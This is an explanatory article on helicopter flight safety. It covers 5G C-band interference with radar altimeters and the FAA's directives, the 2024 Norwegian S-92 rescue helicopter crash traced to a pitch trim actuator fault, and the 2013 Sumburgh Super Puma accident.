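ALPA, a North American pilots' union, reminded the FAA of an aeroplane accident that began with a false height reading. In 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 was approaching Amsterdam when a faulty radar altimeter showed that the aircraft was practically on the ground. The automatic throttle cut the power, and the aircraft stalled and crashed short of the runway. The accident shows what a false reading can do, but because the altimeter itself was faulty, it isn't evidence of how often a phone signal might cause one.

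### The directives of 2021 and 2023

Radar altimeters use frequencies from 4.2 to 4.4 GHz. Until 2020, the main users of nearby frequencies were satellite services, whose signals were too weak to interfere with the altimeters. In March of that year, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio frequencies in the United States, opened the band from 3.7 to 3.98 GHz to phone networks, whose transmitters are far more powerful.

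The two bands are 220 MHz apart, but a strong transmitter's main signal can still swamp an altimeter that doesn't filter it out well enough. The transmitter can also leak weak "spurious" emissions into the altimeter's own band, where a filter can't remove them without removing the echo too.

A month after the FCC's decision, RTCA, which writes technical standards for aircraft equipment, set up a task force of manufacturers, operators and FAA staff. In October 2020 the task force reported "a major risk" of harmful interference to every type of civil aircraft, including helicopters. It found that interference was more likely and more severe at low altitude. Aircraft and altimeter makers reached similar conclusions in their analyses, and the FAA concluded that nobody had shown altimeters to be immune to the signals the new rules allowed.

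On 7 December 2021 it issued an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition. AD 2021-23-13 applied to all helicopters with a radar altimeter. The FAA expected the networks to start on 5 January, so it skipped the usual round of public comment. In areas that it would identify by notices to pilots, the directive prohibited four operations:

- offshore approaches that use the radar altimeter for the minimum height, for which crews must use a barometric minimum instead;
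- hover autopilot modes that need radar altimeter data;
- search-and-rescue autopilot modes that need it;
- takeoffs and landings under any procedure that requires it, including some that allow for an engine failure.

AD 2023-11-07 replaced it in June 2023, keeping the four prohibitions but dropping the list of areas. The prohibitions now apply throughout the contiguous United States and up to 12 nautical miles offshore, according to the FAA's *5g c-band Rotorcraft*. Helicopters are exempt if their altimeters can tolerate set levels of both kinds of interference.

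The ban became nationwide because the first phone companies, which had limited their power for a year and a half, were about to raise it, and the FAA expected 19 more companies to begin transmitting. The FAA had no agreement with the new companies to tell it where their towers stood, so it couldn't mark out the places where an ordinary altimeter was still safe to use.

According to the Federal Register, about 5,500 US helicopters had a radar altimeter, but only 1,128 were equipped for the prohibited operations. Their owners could fit a filter for up to $10,040 or replace the altimeter for up to $40,000. The FAA warned that interference could affect the most susceptible altimeters up to 20 miles beyond the 12-mile limit, which marks the edge of US airspace.

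### The rule of July 2026

On 22 July 2026 the FCC voted to auction the frequencies from 3.98 to 4.14 GHz as well, which will bring phone signals within 60 MHz of the altimeters' band. Companies may start using the new frequencies in December 2030 in the 75 largest markets and in July 2031 elsewhere, according to the FCC (2026).

Two days later, the FAA signed a matching rule, *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026), which sets a tougher standard for every radar altimeter on aircraft flying in the contiguous states. Honeywell, an altimeter maker, agreed that no existing model meets the standard. US airlines and larger foreign carriers have until 30 December 2030 to comply. Everyone else, including most commercial helicopter operators, has until 31 October 2034. NBAA's *Government-Industry Collaboration Key to Workable Radio Altimeter Mandate* (2026) confirms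 that the rule appeared in the Federal Register on 31 July with both dates unchanged.

From 31 December 2030, almost four years before the deadline for helicopters to meet the new standard, the FAA plans to impose the same kinds of restriction on any that don't yet meet it. They would lose their hover and search-and-rescue modes throughout the contiguous states. US rules also require a radar altimeter for flights with night-vision goggles, so crews with an unprotected one would need an exemption. Marr and Harrison (2026), in *New FAA rule sets radio altimeter retrofit deadlines*, a notice from the helicopter trade association VAI, warn that this could disrupt air ambulances, police and offshore flights well before 2034.

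The rule lets the FAA excuse an aircraft from the deadline in rare cases, but that aircraft still could not use its automatic hover.

The FAA is more lenient with equipment that only warns the crew. Until 2034, a terrain warning system that uses an unprotected altimeter may give false alerts or fail to alert near a transmitter. The FAA accepts this as a temporary loss of a safety benefit, not an unsafe condition. The unsafe condition it identified in 2023 involved operations where automatic equipment acts on the altimeter's reading. According to the manufacturer Bell, most helicopter terrain warning systems don't use the radar altimeter.

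### How likely was interference?

Aviation bodies based their case on predictions. Before the American networks were running, RTCA's task force compared the performance of altimeters with the signals it expected. The comparison was a good reason for caution close to the ground, where a crew has little time to notice an error, but the task force could not determine from it how often a helicopter in service would encounter harmful interference.

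Those who doubted the risk could point to some other countries, where networks were already using similar frequencies by 2021. The FAA replied that some of those countries had imposed temporary precautions, and that American rules allowed more powerful transmitters in rural areas. During the 2026 rulemaking, one member of the public objected that no systemic interference had occurred in the United States and that the existing precautions were working.

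That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because the phone companies had voluntarily limited their power and spurious emissions, and the directives had stopped unprotected helicopters from using the modes most at risk. It doesn't show what would happen at full power. The voluntary limits were due to end on 1 January 2028, though in June 2026 AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon said they were prepared to extend them until the new frequencies open.

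By then the two industries agreed on most of the engineering. CTIA, the wireless companies' trade association, accepted the proposed limits on transmitter power and height. It also cited recent studies in which existing filters had worked better than expected. The main remaining dispute was how close an aircraft might come to a transmitter.

The strength of a signal falls with the square of the distance:

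S = P / (4πr²)

Here P is the transmitter's effective power and r the distance from it. At the legal limit, a base station's strongest beam is equivalent to about 3,160 watts per megahertz radiated equally in all directions. Half of that is in each polarisation (the orientation of the radio wave). The FAA wanted altimeters to work 35 feet, or 10.7 metres, from the antenna:

S = 1,580 / (4π × 10.7²)

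This comes to about 1.1 watts per square metre per megahertz. The FAA multiplied it by four as a safety margin, and the standard requires altimeters to withstand about twice the result, 8.9 watts, at the nearest frequency open to phone networks. CTIA proposed a sideways distance of 300 feet, where the signal would be 73 times weaker than at 35 feet.

CTIA had taken its figure from FAA advice on how far an airliner with a failed engine should stay from obstacles. The FAA answered that its heliport guidance allows a building or antenna as close as 45 feet to the centre of a small landing site. That reply is convincing for helicopters, since much of their work is close to buildings. But 35 feet was stricter than the FAA's own 2023 standard, which assumed that a helicopter would stay at least 75 feet to the side of a transmitter and 50 feet above it. Embraer, the Brazilian aircraft maker, noted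 that Brazil's regulator had once judged 35 feet too cautious. Lockheed Martin thought it was not cautious enough, because a drone might fly within 10 feet.

CTIA produced a survey of nearly 12,500 sites to show that spurious signals from several base stations would rarely add up in one place. More than 88 percent of the sites had a single base station, about 11 percent had two, and one site had three. The FAA searched the locations that phone companies had given it and found more than 230 with three transmitters. It still reduced its allowance for combined signals from a factor of four to about three.

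Both counts can be correct, because CTIA was describing a typical tower and the FAA was looking for the worst one. The FAA does not let safety at most sites make up for danger at a few, since a badly placed transmitter beside a heliport would threaten every flight there. It therefore needed to show only that harmful interference could plausibly happen somewhere. Its evidence supports that, but does not establish that interference was common.

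Airlines estimated that new altimeters would cost at least $4.5 billion, and aviation groups wanted the winners of the upper C-band auction to pay. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC to Vote on Upper C-band Auction Rules in July* reported that wireless carriers opposed the idea. The FCC sided with the aviation groups and expects rebates for the new altimeters to total between $3.83 billion and $5.71 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Airline Rebates Could Reach $5.7 Billion After Upper C-Band Auction* (2026).

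### Who decides whether to trust the height

In 2023 Bell asked the FAA to allow automatic hovering in visual conditions, arguing that an attentive pilot could see the helicopter sinking and take over. The FAA refused because it could not rule out an unsafe condition even in clear weather. A helicopter that begins to sink at 5 feet per second from a 40-foot hover reaches the surface in eight seconds, and over smooth water the pilot has few visual cues for judging height. Bell's argument is stronger for a higher hover over ground with plenty of detail, but the directive does not treat that case differently.

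Sikorsky asked for an exemption for rescue and ambulance flights because the ban could prevent crews from saving lives. The FAA turned that down too, saying a false reading is equally dangerous whatever the purpose of the flight. It did not weigh that danger against the risk of leaving someone in the water.

The FAA expects safety to improve when owners remove an altimeter that is unprotected against interference and that pilots use only for information, because misleading height readings are dangerous and make pilots distrust the instrument.

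An autopilot can respond when the altimeter reports a failure, but it can't distinguish a plausible false height from a true one. Engineers therefore test the altimeter beforehand, regulators decide which signals it has to withstand, and pilots consult the helicopter's flight manual to see which modes are available. Under the FAA's plan, a rescue helicopter with a filter that met the 2023 standard could hover automatically off the coast of Florida on 30 December 2030, but the next day, with the same equipment, it would need a pilot to control its height.

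## The Norwegian S-92 accident of 2024: an automatic approach to a hover that failed

An automatic approach can fail even when the autopilot has the right height. On the evening of 28 February 2024, a Sikorsky S-92A rescue helicopter, registered LN-OIJ, was slowing to an automatic hover over the sea west of Bergen, Norway. The nose rose to slow the helicopter, as it should, but kept rising until the helicopter flew backwards and fell into the water. One of the six people aboard died.

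The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's final report, *Air accident in the sea west of Sotra, Vestland County, Norway* (2026), concludes that the trim actuator that moves the cyclic forwards and backwards probably failed. The S-92 has only one for that axis. The report adds that a crew can always override the actuator. Whether this crew could do so in practice depends on how much time the pilots had, what they could see, and what they knew about a normal approach.

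### A training flight in the dark

Bristow Norway operated LN-OIJ for the energy company Equinor. The flight was to retrain a rescue swimmer who had been on sick leave. A senior rescue swimmer, a hoist operator, a nurse and the two pilots were also on board. They planned to drop a radio beacon in the sea, practise hoisting with a ship, and then find and pick up the beacon.

The crew took off at 18:24, and by 18:43 it was officially night. The co-pilot flew first and used another of the automatic rescue modes, which worked normally, to descend for the beacon drop. The commander then took over, and the crew spent about half an hour hoisting people to and from a cargo ship.

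When they went back for the beacon, the pilots could see almost nothing outside except a few distant lights. Cloud covered the stars, and the moon was below the horizon. The wind blew at about 35 knots (65 km/h) over waves of three to four metres. The crew in the cabin had night-vision goggles, but the pilots did not.

The autopilot brought the helicopter down to 200 feet, and 47 seconds later the co-pilot saw the beacon's light about a nautical mile ahead. The commander flew over it and told the co-pilot to engage a mode called "Mark on Top". This was at about 19:35, four and a half minutes before the crash.

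### What Mark on Top does

An S-92 equipped for rescue has eight autopilot modes that the passenger version lacks. Four bring the helicopter from high, fast flight to low, slow flight, three hold a hover, and one climbs away. One of the first four, Mark on Top, lets a crew that has just passed over a person in the water come back and stop beside them.

The pilot flies over the target and presses a key. The helicopter must be flying faster than 50 knots (93 km/h) and below 2,000 feet by radar altimeter. The computers then store the latitude, longitude and wind direction. The autopilot flies a descending turn, to the left or right depending on the wind, and flies back into the wind towards the stored point. It slows to a hover with the point about 50 metres ahead and 50 metres to the right, where the hoist operator and the pilot in the right-hand seat can both see it. The standard hover height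 is 50 feet, but Bristow's crews always set it to 150 feet.

The autopilot flies to the stored position, but an object floating there drifts away. LN-OIJ's beacon had already drifted 2.5 nautical miles (4.6 km) north in just over an hour. At that rate, it would have moved about another 300 metres while the helicopter was turning and slowing down. A helicopter heading south into the wind would therefore pass over the beacon before reaching its hover point. The commander expected this, and at 19:39:06 told the crew that they would overfly the beacon a little and have to back up.

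### How the autopilot controls speed

To slow down, the autopilot raises the nose, which tilts the rotor's thrust backwards. On LN-OIJ it did this through the pitch trim actuator. The investigators describe the S-92's speed control in simplified form, starting from the difference between the chosen speed v₀ and the actual speed v:

Δv = v₀ − v

The computer multiplies this difference by a gain to get the acceleration it wants:

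a₀ = kₐ Δv, limited to ±1.5 knots per second

With an illustrative gain of 0.1, the computer would command a deceleration of 4 knots per second if the helicopter were flying 40 knots too fast, but the limit reduces this to 1.5. Once the helicopter is only 10 knots too fast, the computer commands just 1 knot per second, so the aircraft slows more gently as it nears its target.

Next, the computer subtracts the actual acceleration a from the wanted one:

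Δa = a₀ − a

It turns the result into a target pitch angle made of two parts, with nose-up positive:

θₚ = −kₚ Δa, limited to ±5 degrees

dθᵢ/dt = −kᵢ Δa, limited to ±2 degrees per second

θ₀ = θₚ + θᵢ, limited to ±20 degrees

The proportional part, θₚ, responds immediately to the current error. The integral part, θᵢ, is an integrator like the one that removes a steady drift in a hover, and it has its own limit of ±20 degrees. The total cannot change faster than 2 degrees per second.

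If the helicopter should be slowing by 1.5 knots per second but is slowing by only 1, Δa is −0.5. With kₚ at 4 and kᵢ at 1, again illustrative values, the proportional part immediately adds 2 degrees of nose-up, and the integral part adds half a degree every second. As the deceleration approaches 1.5, the proportional part falls to zero and the integral part holds the angle by itself. Since the proportional part can never supply more than 5 degrees, at least half of the 10 to 12 degrees in a normal Mark on Top approach must come from the integral part.

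A second calculation compares the target angle with the actual one and sets how far the actuator moves the stick. Its proportional part has its own limit of about 8 percent of stick travel in either direction.

### Why the integral part freezes

A spring sits between the actuator's motor and the stick, so a pilot can push the stick away from where the motor is holding it. A sensor measures how far the spring has stretched or twisted, and the computers use this to detect force on the stick. When the force reaches 3 percent, the computers hold the integral part at its current value.

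Sikorsky's engineers assumed that such a force comes from a pilot overriding the autopilot. For example, a pilot might keep the nose low for six seconds to avoid hitting something while the autopilot tries to slow down. If the integral part started at 8 degrees and kept growing at 2 degrees per second, it would reach 20 degrees by the time the pilot let go, and the nose would swing up sharply. Freezing the integral part at 8 degrees prevents that swing.

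The same precaution causes trouble if the force comes from a fault. With the integral part frozen, the target angle can move only 5 degrees either side of the frozen value. If that value were 12 degrees nose-up, the autopilot could not set a target below 7 degrees nose-up, even after the helicopter had stopped and begun to fly backwards. The autopilot would have lost most of its ability to correct the speed, so the pilots would have to correct it themselves.

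When this happens, the label for the affected axis at the top of the main flight display changes from green to yellow. But yellow can mean either that the autopilot is still controlling the axis, though less well than usual, or that it has stopped controlling it.

### The last fifteen seconds

The recorded data looked normal until about 15 seconds before the end. The helicopter was by then at 150 feet and slowing towards 10 knots, according to FlightGlobal's account of the investigators' first findings. Its nose then rose from 8.9 to 29.6 degrees in ten seconds. The table combines the cockpit recording with the flight data, and their timings match only to within a second or so. The angles marked "about" assume that the nose rose at a steady rate.

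| Local time | Nose-up angle | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19:39:19 | normal | The commander says the helicopter will stop shortly |
| 19:39:31 | 8.9° | The nose starts to rise |
| 19:39:32 | about 11° | The stick moves back, at a ground speed of 13.5 knots |
| 19:39:33 | about 13° | Stick force reaches 3 percent; the pitch label turns yellow |
| 19:39:35 | about 17° | The co-pilot says "It should level out" |
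| 19:39:37 | about 21° | Recorded stick force peaks at 6 percent |
| 19:39:41 | about 30° | The commander pushes the stick forward and calls out that the nose is rising |
| 19:39:43 | falling | The commander announces a go-around and raises the collective |
| 19:39:46 | 11.7° at the last reliable reading | The helicopter hits the sea |

The first backward movement of the stick would not have alarmed anyone. Seventeen days earlier, on a Mark on Top approach that ended normally, LN-OIJ's stick had also begun to move back once the ground speed fell below 14.5 knots. The investigators saw the same pattern on several other flights, but on 28 February the nose kept rising.

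The helicopter could reach 40 knots backwards so soon because it was tilted back. By the formula a = g tan θ, a rotor tilted back by 30 degrees while still supporting the aircraft's weight accelerates it backwards at 5.7 m/s², or 11 knots every second. The fuselage angle is only a rough guide to the rotor's tilt, but even half that acceleration would produce most of the 40 knots in the five seconds between the commander's push and the impact.

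Flying backwards also reduced the rotor's lift. The helicopter was facing a wind of 33 to 35 knots, so it had about 34 knots of airspeed while it hovered in place. As it moved backwards with the wind, its airspeed dropped almost to zero. A rotor needs more power at very low airspeed, and if the helicopter is also sinking, the rotor can enter vortex ring state, in which it descends into its own downwash. The investigators concluded that this had happened by the time the pilots reacted, and that the helicopter was then beyond recovery. Raising the collective does not cure vortex ring state, and the commander had little more than 100 feet in which to try anything else.

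The equipment gave the crew very little warning. The flight recorders show no caution from the autopilot. The helicopter's warning system called out "minimums" as the recording ended.

### What probably failed

The autopilot's computers kept eight minutes of data that no other recorder held, including the position of the pitch trim. From about 19:39:33 the trim moved steadily nose-down, up to about 11.5 percent. The computers were therefore commanding less nose-up while the nose continued to rise. The stick did not begin to move forward for about four seconds. This suggests that the fault lay between the computers and the stick, not in the calculation of speed.

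The computers had also recorded a force on the stick, but both pilots said they had not touched it. The commander had been guarding the controls, ready to act, as always when the autopilot was flying. In the hangar, investigators disconnected the control linkages and found that the pitch linkage moved freely, so it did not appear to have jammed.

The investigators then took the actuators to the United States, where the manufacturers tested them. According to the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's preliminary report, *Accident in the sea vest of Sotra, Vestland County, Norway* (2024), two of the twelve circuit boards in the four trim actuators were physically damaged and failed their tests, including one in the pitch actuator. AIN's *Business Aircraft Accident Reports* (2026) identifies the failed part as a Schmitt trigger, a small component that turns a wavering voltage into a clean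 on-or-off signal. It belonged to the circuits that measure the spring's deflection and the motor's current. A fault there could make the computers register a force that nobody was applying, which would explain why the data contradicted the pilots.

The failed board is not conclusive by itself, because the helicopter had spent more than two days under 218 metres of seawater. The second damaged board came from a different actuator, but the aircraft had behaved abnormally only in pitch, so the crash or the water may have damaged that board. The case for the pitch actuator is stronger because the location of the fault matches the recorder data.

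In August 2024 the investigators wrote that the fault appeared capable of explaining the movement. By February 2025 they were confident that it could, according to the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Investigation of aviation accident west of Sotra* (2025). The final report calls the failure "likely". Even with good sound recordings and flight data from three sources, the investigators could not determine unambiguously what had happened. They wanted a cockpit video, which would have shown how the pilots handled the controls. Without one, nobody can completely rule out that a hand resting on the stick caused the force, although the pilots' statements and the damaged circuit are evidence against this.

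### Why the nose went past 20 degrees

The actuator explains only part of the movement. To recreate the accident in a flight simulator, the investigators had to pull the stick much further back than it had moved in the helicopter. Sikorsky got the same result in its own simulator, so something besides the stick was pushing the nose up.

Sikorsky fed the recorded data into GenHel, its mathematical model of the helicopter. The engineers allowed the model's stick position to differ from the recorded one by up to 10 percent, a tolerance taken from the US rules for approving simulators. The model's pitch angle could match the recorded one only if its stick moved outside that range, and moved backwards while the real stick was moving forwards.

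The engineers ruled out gusts and a stalled rotor because neither had enough effect. That left the rotor's wake, the air the rotor pushes down and back. At about 20 degrees nose-up and low speed, the wake would have begun to strike the horizontal tail and lift the nose further. When the engineers strengthened this effect in the model, its output matched the accident. They concluded that the nose had risen the last 10 degrees even though the stick was already moving forward.

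The model was adjusted to fit this one accident, so the match does not prove the explanation. Sikorsky, as the aircraft's manufacturer, also had an interest in the result. But the engineers calculated the direction of the wake from the flight data and found that it passed over the tail at the right moment. They also judged the size of the adjustment reasonable.

If they are right, taking over at 25 degrees is quite different from taking over at 15. At 15 degrees the pilot works against a spring, while at 25 the pilot also has to overcome air pushing on the tail, and the nose may keep rising for a second or two after the correct control input. Bristow's pilots could not have learned this in training, because they trained in the simulator that failed to reproduce the accident.

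### Could the crew always override it?

The S-92's autopilot has two of almost everything, including the computers, but only one trim actuator for each axis. Like the Seahawk's, the pitch actuator moves slowly and a pilot can overpower it, so a failure should be a nuisance rather than a danger. The investigators called it a "non-critical component" in 2025 for this reason. They were right physically, since a clutch lets a pilot force the stick past the actuator, and the nose did come down after the commander pushed.

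But to override the autopilot, a pilot must also notice the fault, decide that the autopilot is wrong and act while there is still height to recover. The flight manual's drill for a runaway trim actuator allows time for all of this, and is plainly meant for a helicopter in cruise. The pilot presses the trim release buttons while correcting the attitude, slows to 120 knots or less, and then switches off the faulty axis. According to the manual, the stability system resists the runaway at first, so the attitude changes slowly until that system reaches the end of its limited travel, and then changes fast. The slow start makes the aircraft easier to control but the fault harder to notice. The commander said that the accident did not feel like the runaways they had practised.

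According to the summary page of the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Report on air accident in the sea west of Sotra, Vestland County* (2026), the crew had between three and six seconds to recognise the problem and take control. The Norwegian text, Statens havarikommisjon's *Rapport om luftfartsulykke i sjøen vest for Sotra, Vestland fylke* (2026), specifies that this time began when a pilot could have seen that the rise was abnormal.

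That moment depends on what a pilot believes is normal. Sikorsky told the investigators after the accident that the nose should not usually exceed 12 to 13 degrees in this mode, but it had not put the figure in the manual for the rescue modes. Bristow, however, considered 15 degrees not uncommon and had seen up to 18. Several S-92 pilots told the investigators that the autopilot was reliable but somewhat slow and imprecise. A crew used to that has reason to wait a little before deciding that something is broken.

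At an average of 2 degrees per second, LN-OIJ's nose passed 13 degrees at about 19:39:33 and 18 degrees about two and a half seconds later. Six seconds from the first point and three seconds from the second both end at around 19:39:39, with the nose near 25 degrees. This is only a reconstruction from the average rate, but it shows that a pilot who knew the missing figure, the 13-degree limit, had about twice as long to save the helicopter as one who had learned from experience to accept 18 degrees.

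The commander pushed the stick at 19:39:41, roughly two seconds too late by this estimate. The commander had noticed the pitch angle increasing, felt that something was off, and sensibly spent part of the time checking the main display against the standby instrument. A visible horizon would have given the commander less reason to doubt the display. Meanwhile, the co-pilot was waiting for the right moment to signal that the cabin crew could open the door. Neither pilot could later remember exactly where they had been looking.

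The pilots had finished their checklist more than two and a half minutes before the final descent, and the commander was describing the approach aloud almost until the nose began to rise, so they were not simply inattentive. The failure was hard to recognise because a failing approach looked the same as a correct one for the first two seconds, and differed only in degree for several more. A crew can also miss the reading on a more familiar instrument, as happened with the airspeed near Sumburgh in 2013.

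Software could have detected the difference sooner. The autopilot's target pitch angle cannot exceed 20 degrees, so any larger angle during an automatic approach means that something other than that target has raised the nose. LN-OIJ passed 20 degrees at about 19:39:36. An alarm at that point would have sounded about five seconds before the commander acted, but only two or three seconds before it was too late. An alarm at 15 degrees would have given about two and a half seconds more, but it would also sound on some normal approaches, and pilots might eventually begin to ignore it.

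### Experienced pilots in new jobs

The commander had flown 7,800 hours in the S-92 and the co-pilot 6,800, mostly carrying offshore workers. The commander had been a rescue co-pilot since 2018 but had qualified as a rescue captain only the previous autumn. Since starting in their new roles, the commander had flown about 39 hours and the co-pilot about 32, with only about seven hours each at night.

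The co-pilot had done all the rescue course's night flying in a simulator, and had since made two night pick-ups from the sea. The commander and co-pilot had flown one night rescue exercise together before the accident. They knew at the briefing that Mark on Top was a weak point, because the commander had not used it for some time and the co-pilot was not very familiar with it.

The investigators found no sign that the two pilots differed much from others who had taken the same training, or that they fell short of the standard that Bristow had set and the Norwegian aviation authority had accepted. They criticised the standard itself, because Bristow's procedures did not clearly define each pilot's tasks during critical phases of flight. Bristow's training for the new contract also differed markedly from its earlier training. The investigators thought this might have left pilots with differing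 ideas of what rescue flying involved. They were cautious about these criticisms because recordings cannot establish whether a better procedure would have made one of the pilots look at the pitch angle three seconds earlier.

The training took place on a tight schedule. In 2022, Equinor had invited bids for rescue helicopters in the southern part of the Norwegian shelf, with 12 months between the award and the start of the service. Both bidders told Equinor that this was short. Bristow won, and about six months before the accident it took on three new rescue bases, including the one at Bergen. The investigators found no evidence that Equinor had used the bidders' warnings to reconsider the effect on flight safety. In their view, everyone involved had concentrated on risks to the start date.

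Equinor's own inquiry was less critical. In *Investigation of SAR-helicopter safety in Equinor after the helicopter accident*, Handal, Østby and colleagues (2024) judged the purchasing process satisfactory, although people had perceived the timeline as tight. Their instructions excluded the causes of the accident, so they could not say whether the schedule had contributed to it. They did find a gap in Equinor's requirements, which treated rescue helicopters as a way to make passenger flights safer and did not specifically mention the risks of flying the rescue helicopters themselves. They pointed out that low flight leaves pilots relatively little time to react, on exercises as well as on real rescues.

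An aircraft with one pitch trim actuator depends on its pilots to take over if that actuator fails. For them to do so within a few seconds, someone has to tell them the normal pitch angle, assign one of them to watch it, and let them practise handling the failure low over the sea at night. As far as the published findings show, none of this had been done for the crew of LN-OIJ.

### In the water, and afterwards

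The impact broke in windows on the left side, and the cabin filled with water at once. The crew had armed the emergency floats, but automatic inflation needed power from the generators, which stopped when the helicopter struck the sea. The helicopter rolled over and later sank. The survivors could not reach the life rafts because the handles were under water and there was fuel on the surface.

Five people got out and waited about 45 minutes in water at 5°C. The co-pilot's heart stopped aboard the rescue helicopter while its crew was still searching for the nurse, so they broke off the search and flew to hospital. The co-pilot survived, despite having a body temperature below 25°C when they landed. A second helicopter later recovered the nurse, who did not survive. The investigators believe that the nurse was not strapped in, lost consciousness in the crash and drowned. Several of the crew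 thought the nurse had been putting away the night-vision goggles. Bristow allowed people to move about the cabin unsecured for necessary tasks as long as the doors were closed, including during the automatic descent.

Bristow has changed that rule, and the nurse must now sit in a four-point harness while the helicopter descends to a hover. Crews now practise escaping with the equipment they fly with. Sikorsky is redesigning the floats so that they can inflate without generator power, and the rafts so that people can release them from a capsized helicopter.

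The recommendation most relevant to the autopilot came in August 2024, when the investigators recommended that Sikorsky immediately tell all operators what pitch angles to expect in automatic flight and put the figures in its manuals. Sikorsky acted on this. The investigators also urged every S-92 operator to train crews to recognise an excessive pitch angle and to agree on what to call out. Bristow had only recently introduced such calls. With a call at 15 degrees, the pilot monitoring can compare the pitch angle with a set limit instead of judging whether the approach feels wrong, though the pilot flying still has to react in time.

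The final report brought the number of recommendations to nine. They cover cockpit cameras, survival equipment, the tendering of rescue contracts and the coordination of rescue flights, among other things. The investigators did not recommend that Sikorsky add a second pitch trim actuator or an alarm for excessive pitch. Pilots still have to catch this failure themselves, though they now know which angle to look for.

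## Sumburgh, 2013: an approach on which the autopilot held the descent and the crew held the speed

Unlike LN-OIJ, the Super Puma that crashed near Sumburgh, Shetland, on 23 August 2013 had a working autopilot. It held the rate of descent the commander had selected. But the commander controlled the power manually and set too little, so the helicopter gradually lost speed. By the time either pilot spoke up, it was flying at 35 knots (65 km/h) about 260 feet above the sea. Four of the 18 people aboard died.

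Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) found no technical fault that contributed to the accident. Its *Report on the accident to AS332 L2 Super Puma helicopter, G-WNSB* (2016) gives two causes: the pilots did not monitor their instruments effectively late in the approach, and they did not level off at the minimum height when they could not see the runway.

### Which control the commander kept

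G-WNSB was bringing 16 offshore workers back from a drilling rig. An extra passenger had ruled out a direct flight to Aberdeen, so the crew planned to refuel at Sumburgh. During the flight, the cloud base there fell to about 300 feet.

The radio beam for runway 09 guided aircraft left and right but not up and down, so this was a non-precision approach. The chart listed a height for each mile from the runway, and the crew had to choose a rate of descent to match. They could go down to 300 feet. If they saw neither the runway nor its lights by then, they had to fly level to a set point and go around.

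The commander, who was the pilot flying, used only three of the autopilot's four axes for the final approach. The autopilot steered along the beam and pitched the nose up or down to hold the selected rate of descent. The commander controlled the speed with the collective, aiming for 80 knots. The co-pilot checked the height against the chart and looked out for the runway.

From January to September 2013, the operator, CHC, flew 3,405 approaches to Aberdeen in this type of Super Puma. The AAIB found that in the last 1,000 feet, crews used three axes, as the Sumburgh crew did, on 59.5 percent of these approaches and four axes on only 13.4 percent. In the rest they used none of the autopilot's path-following modes. CHC's manual allowed three or four axes, and the manufacturer offered no advice on which to choose.

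### Why too little power cost speed

A descending helicopter gets energy from its engines and from the height it gives up. If the two together are less than it needs at its present speed, it slows down:

m v (dv/dt) = P − Pₙ(v) + m g w

Here m is the mass, v the airspeed, g the acceleration due to gravity, w the rate of descent, P the power from the engines and Pₙ(v) the power needed for level flight at speed v. If the autopilot holds w constant and the pilot leaves P too low, v falls. The autopilot raises the nose to stop the rate of descent from increasing, and this tilts the rotor's thrust backwards and slows the helicopter.

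If a Super Puma weighing 9,000 kilograms, an illustrative figure just under the type's maximum, loses 1 knot per second at 80 knots, it is about 190 kilowatts short of the power needed to hold its speed. At 40 knots the same shortfall would slow it by 2 knots per second, because it is flying half as fast. Below about 70 knots the shortfall also grows, because a Super Puma needs more power the slower it flies.

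Another crew had flown the same approach that morning. After slowing at a similar rate, they held 80 knots with 32 percent engine torque. The commander of G-WNSB reached 80 knots, said that would do, and set the torque to about 24 percent.

The seconds before impact in the table are estimates based on the recorded speeds and the AAIB's alert simulations. The helicopter hit the sea at 17:17 UTC (18:17 local time).

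| Seconds before impact | Height | Airspeed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 80 | 1,050 feet | 110 knots | The commander lowers the collective and torque settles at 18 percent |
| about 45 | 630 feet | 80 knots | The commander raises torque to about 24 percent |
| about 30 | 460 feet | 67 knots | The helicopter is two nautical miles out and 250 feet below the charted path |
| about 13 | 300 feet | 40 knots | An automatic voice calls "check height"; the commander acknowledges it |
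| about 11 | 260 feet | 35 knots | The co-pilot points out the speed; the nose is 20 degrees up |
| about 8 | 230 feet | under 30 knots | The commander is adding power, but the descent steepens |

Just before the co-pilot's warning, the commander also seems to have reduced the selected rate of descent from about 550 feet per minute to 424, the last recorded setting. A three-degree path requires almost exactly that rate at 80 knots in still air, so it would have suited the speed the commander apparently meant to hold. At the actual speed, the change made matters worse, because a 9,000-kilogram helicopter descending that much more slowly loses another 56 kilowatts of the power it gets from giving up height, and the autopilot had to raise the nose further.

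When the commander did pull up the collective, torque rose about 14 percentage points per second, so it took some seven seconds to peak at 120 percent. By then the helicopter was sinking at 1,800 feet per minute in vortex ring state. The manufacturer estimated that the rotor had lost 30 to 45 percent of its normal lift over the last eight seconds.

### An approach that passed at 1,000 feet

Operators set stabilised-approach limits so that a crew in cloud has few corrections left to make near the ground. CHC's pilots had to meet these by 1,000 feet:

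- the helicopter is on the correct path and ready for landing, with the briefings and nearly all the checks finished;
- it needs only small changes of attitude, heading and power to stay on the path;
- it descends at no more than 600 feet per minute, unless the chart requires more;
- it is flying at the correct speed for the procedure.

If the approach went outside the limits at any time after that, the crew had to go around.

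At 1,000 feet G-WNSB was flying at 108 knots, descending at about 660 feet per minute and 30 feet above the charted path. The AAIB judged that it met the criteria. CHC recommended any speed from 80 to 120 knots, and following the path at 120 knots required a descent of 640 feet per minute. But this is a generous reading of "small changes", because holding 80 knots would have required raising torque from 18 percent to around 32. The speed was also falling by about a knot per second, with a little over a minute to go before the minimum height of 300 feet. The helicopter reached that height at about 40 knots, as expected at that rate.

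A single speed check at 1,000 feet could not reveal the loss of airspeed. A fixed approach speed would have made it obvious, since any reading below the target would have been wrong. One of the two human-factors specialists who studied the accident for the AAIB said that a lapse of attention would have mattered less if the crew had established a steady speed and descent early on.

The approach later broke the limits. Because the helicopter was slowing while its rate of descent stayed nearly the same, its path became steeper. It reached 710 feet, the charted height for two miles out, when it was still 2.4 miles out, and the co-pilot called the profile good. By two miles it was 250 feet too low. The co-pilot told investigators that flying below the profile was allowed and that other crews did it.

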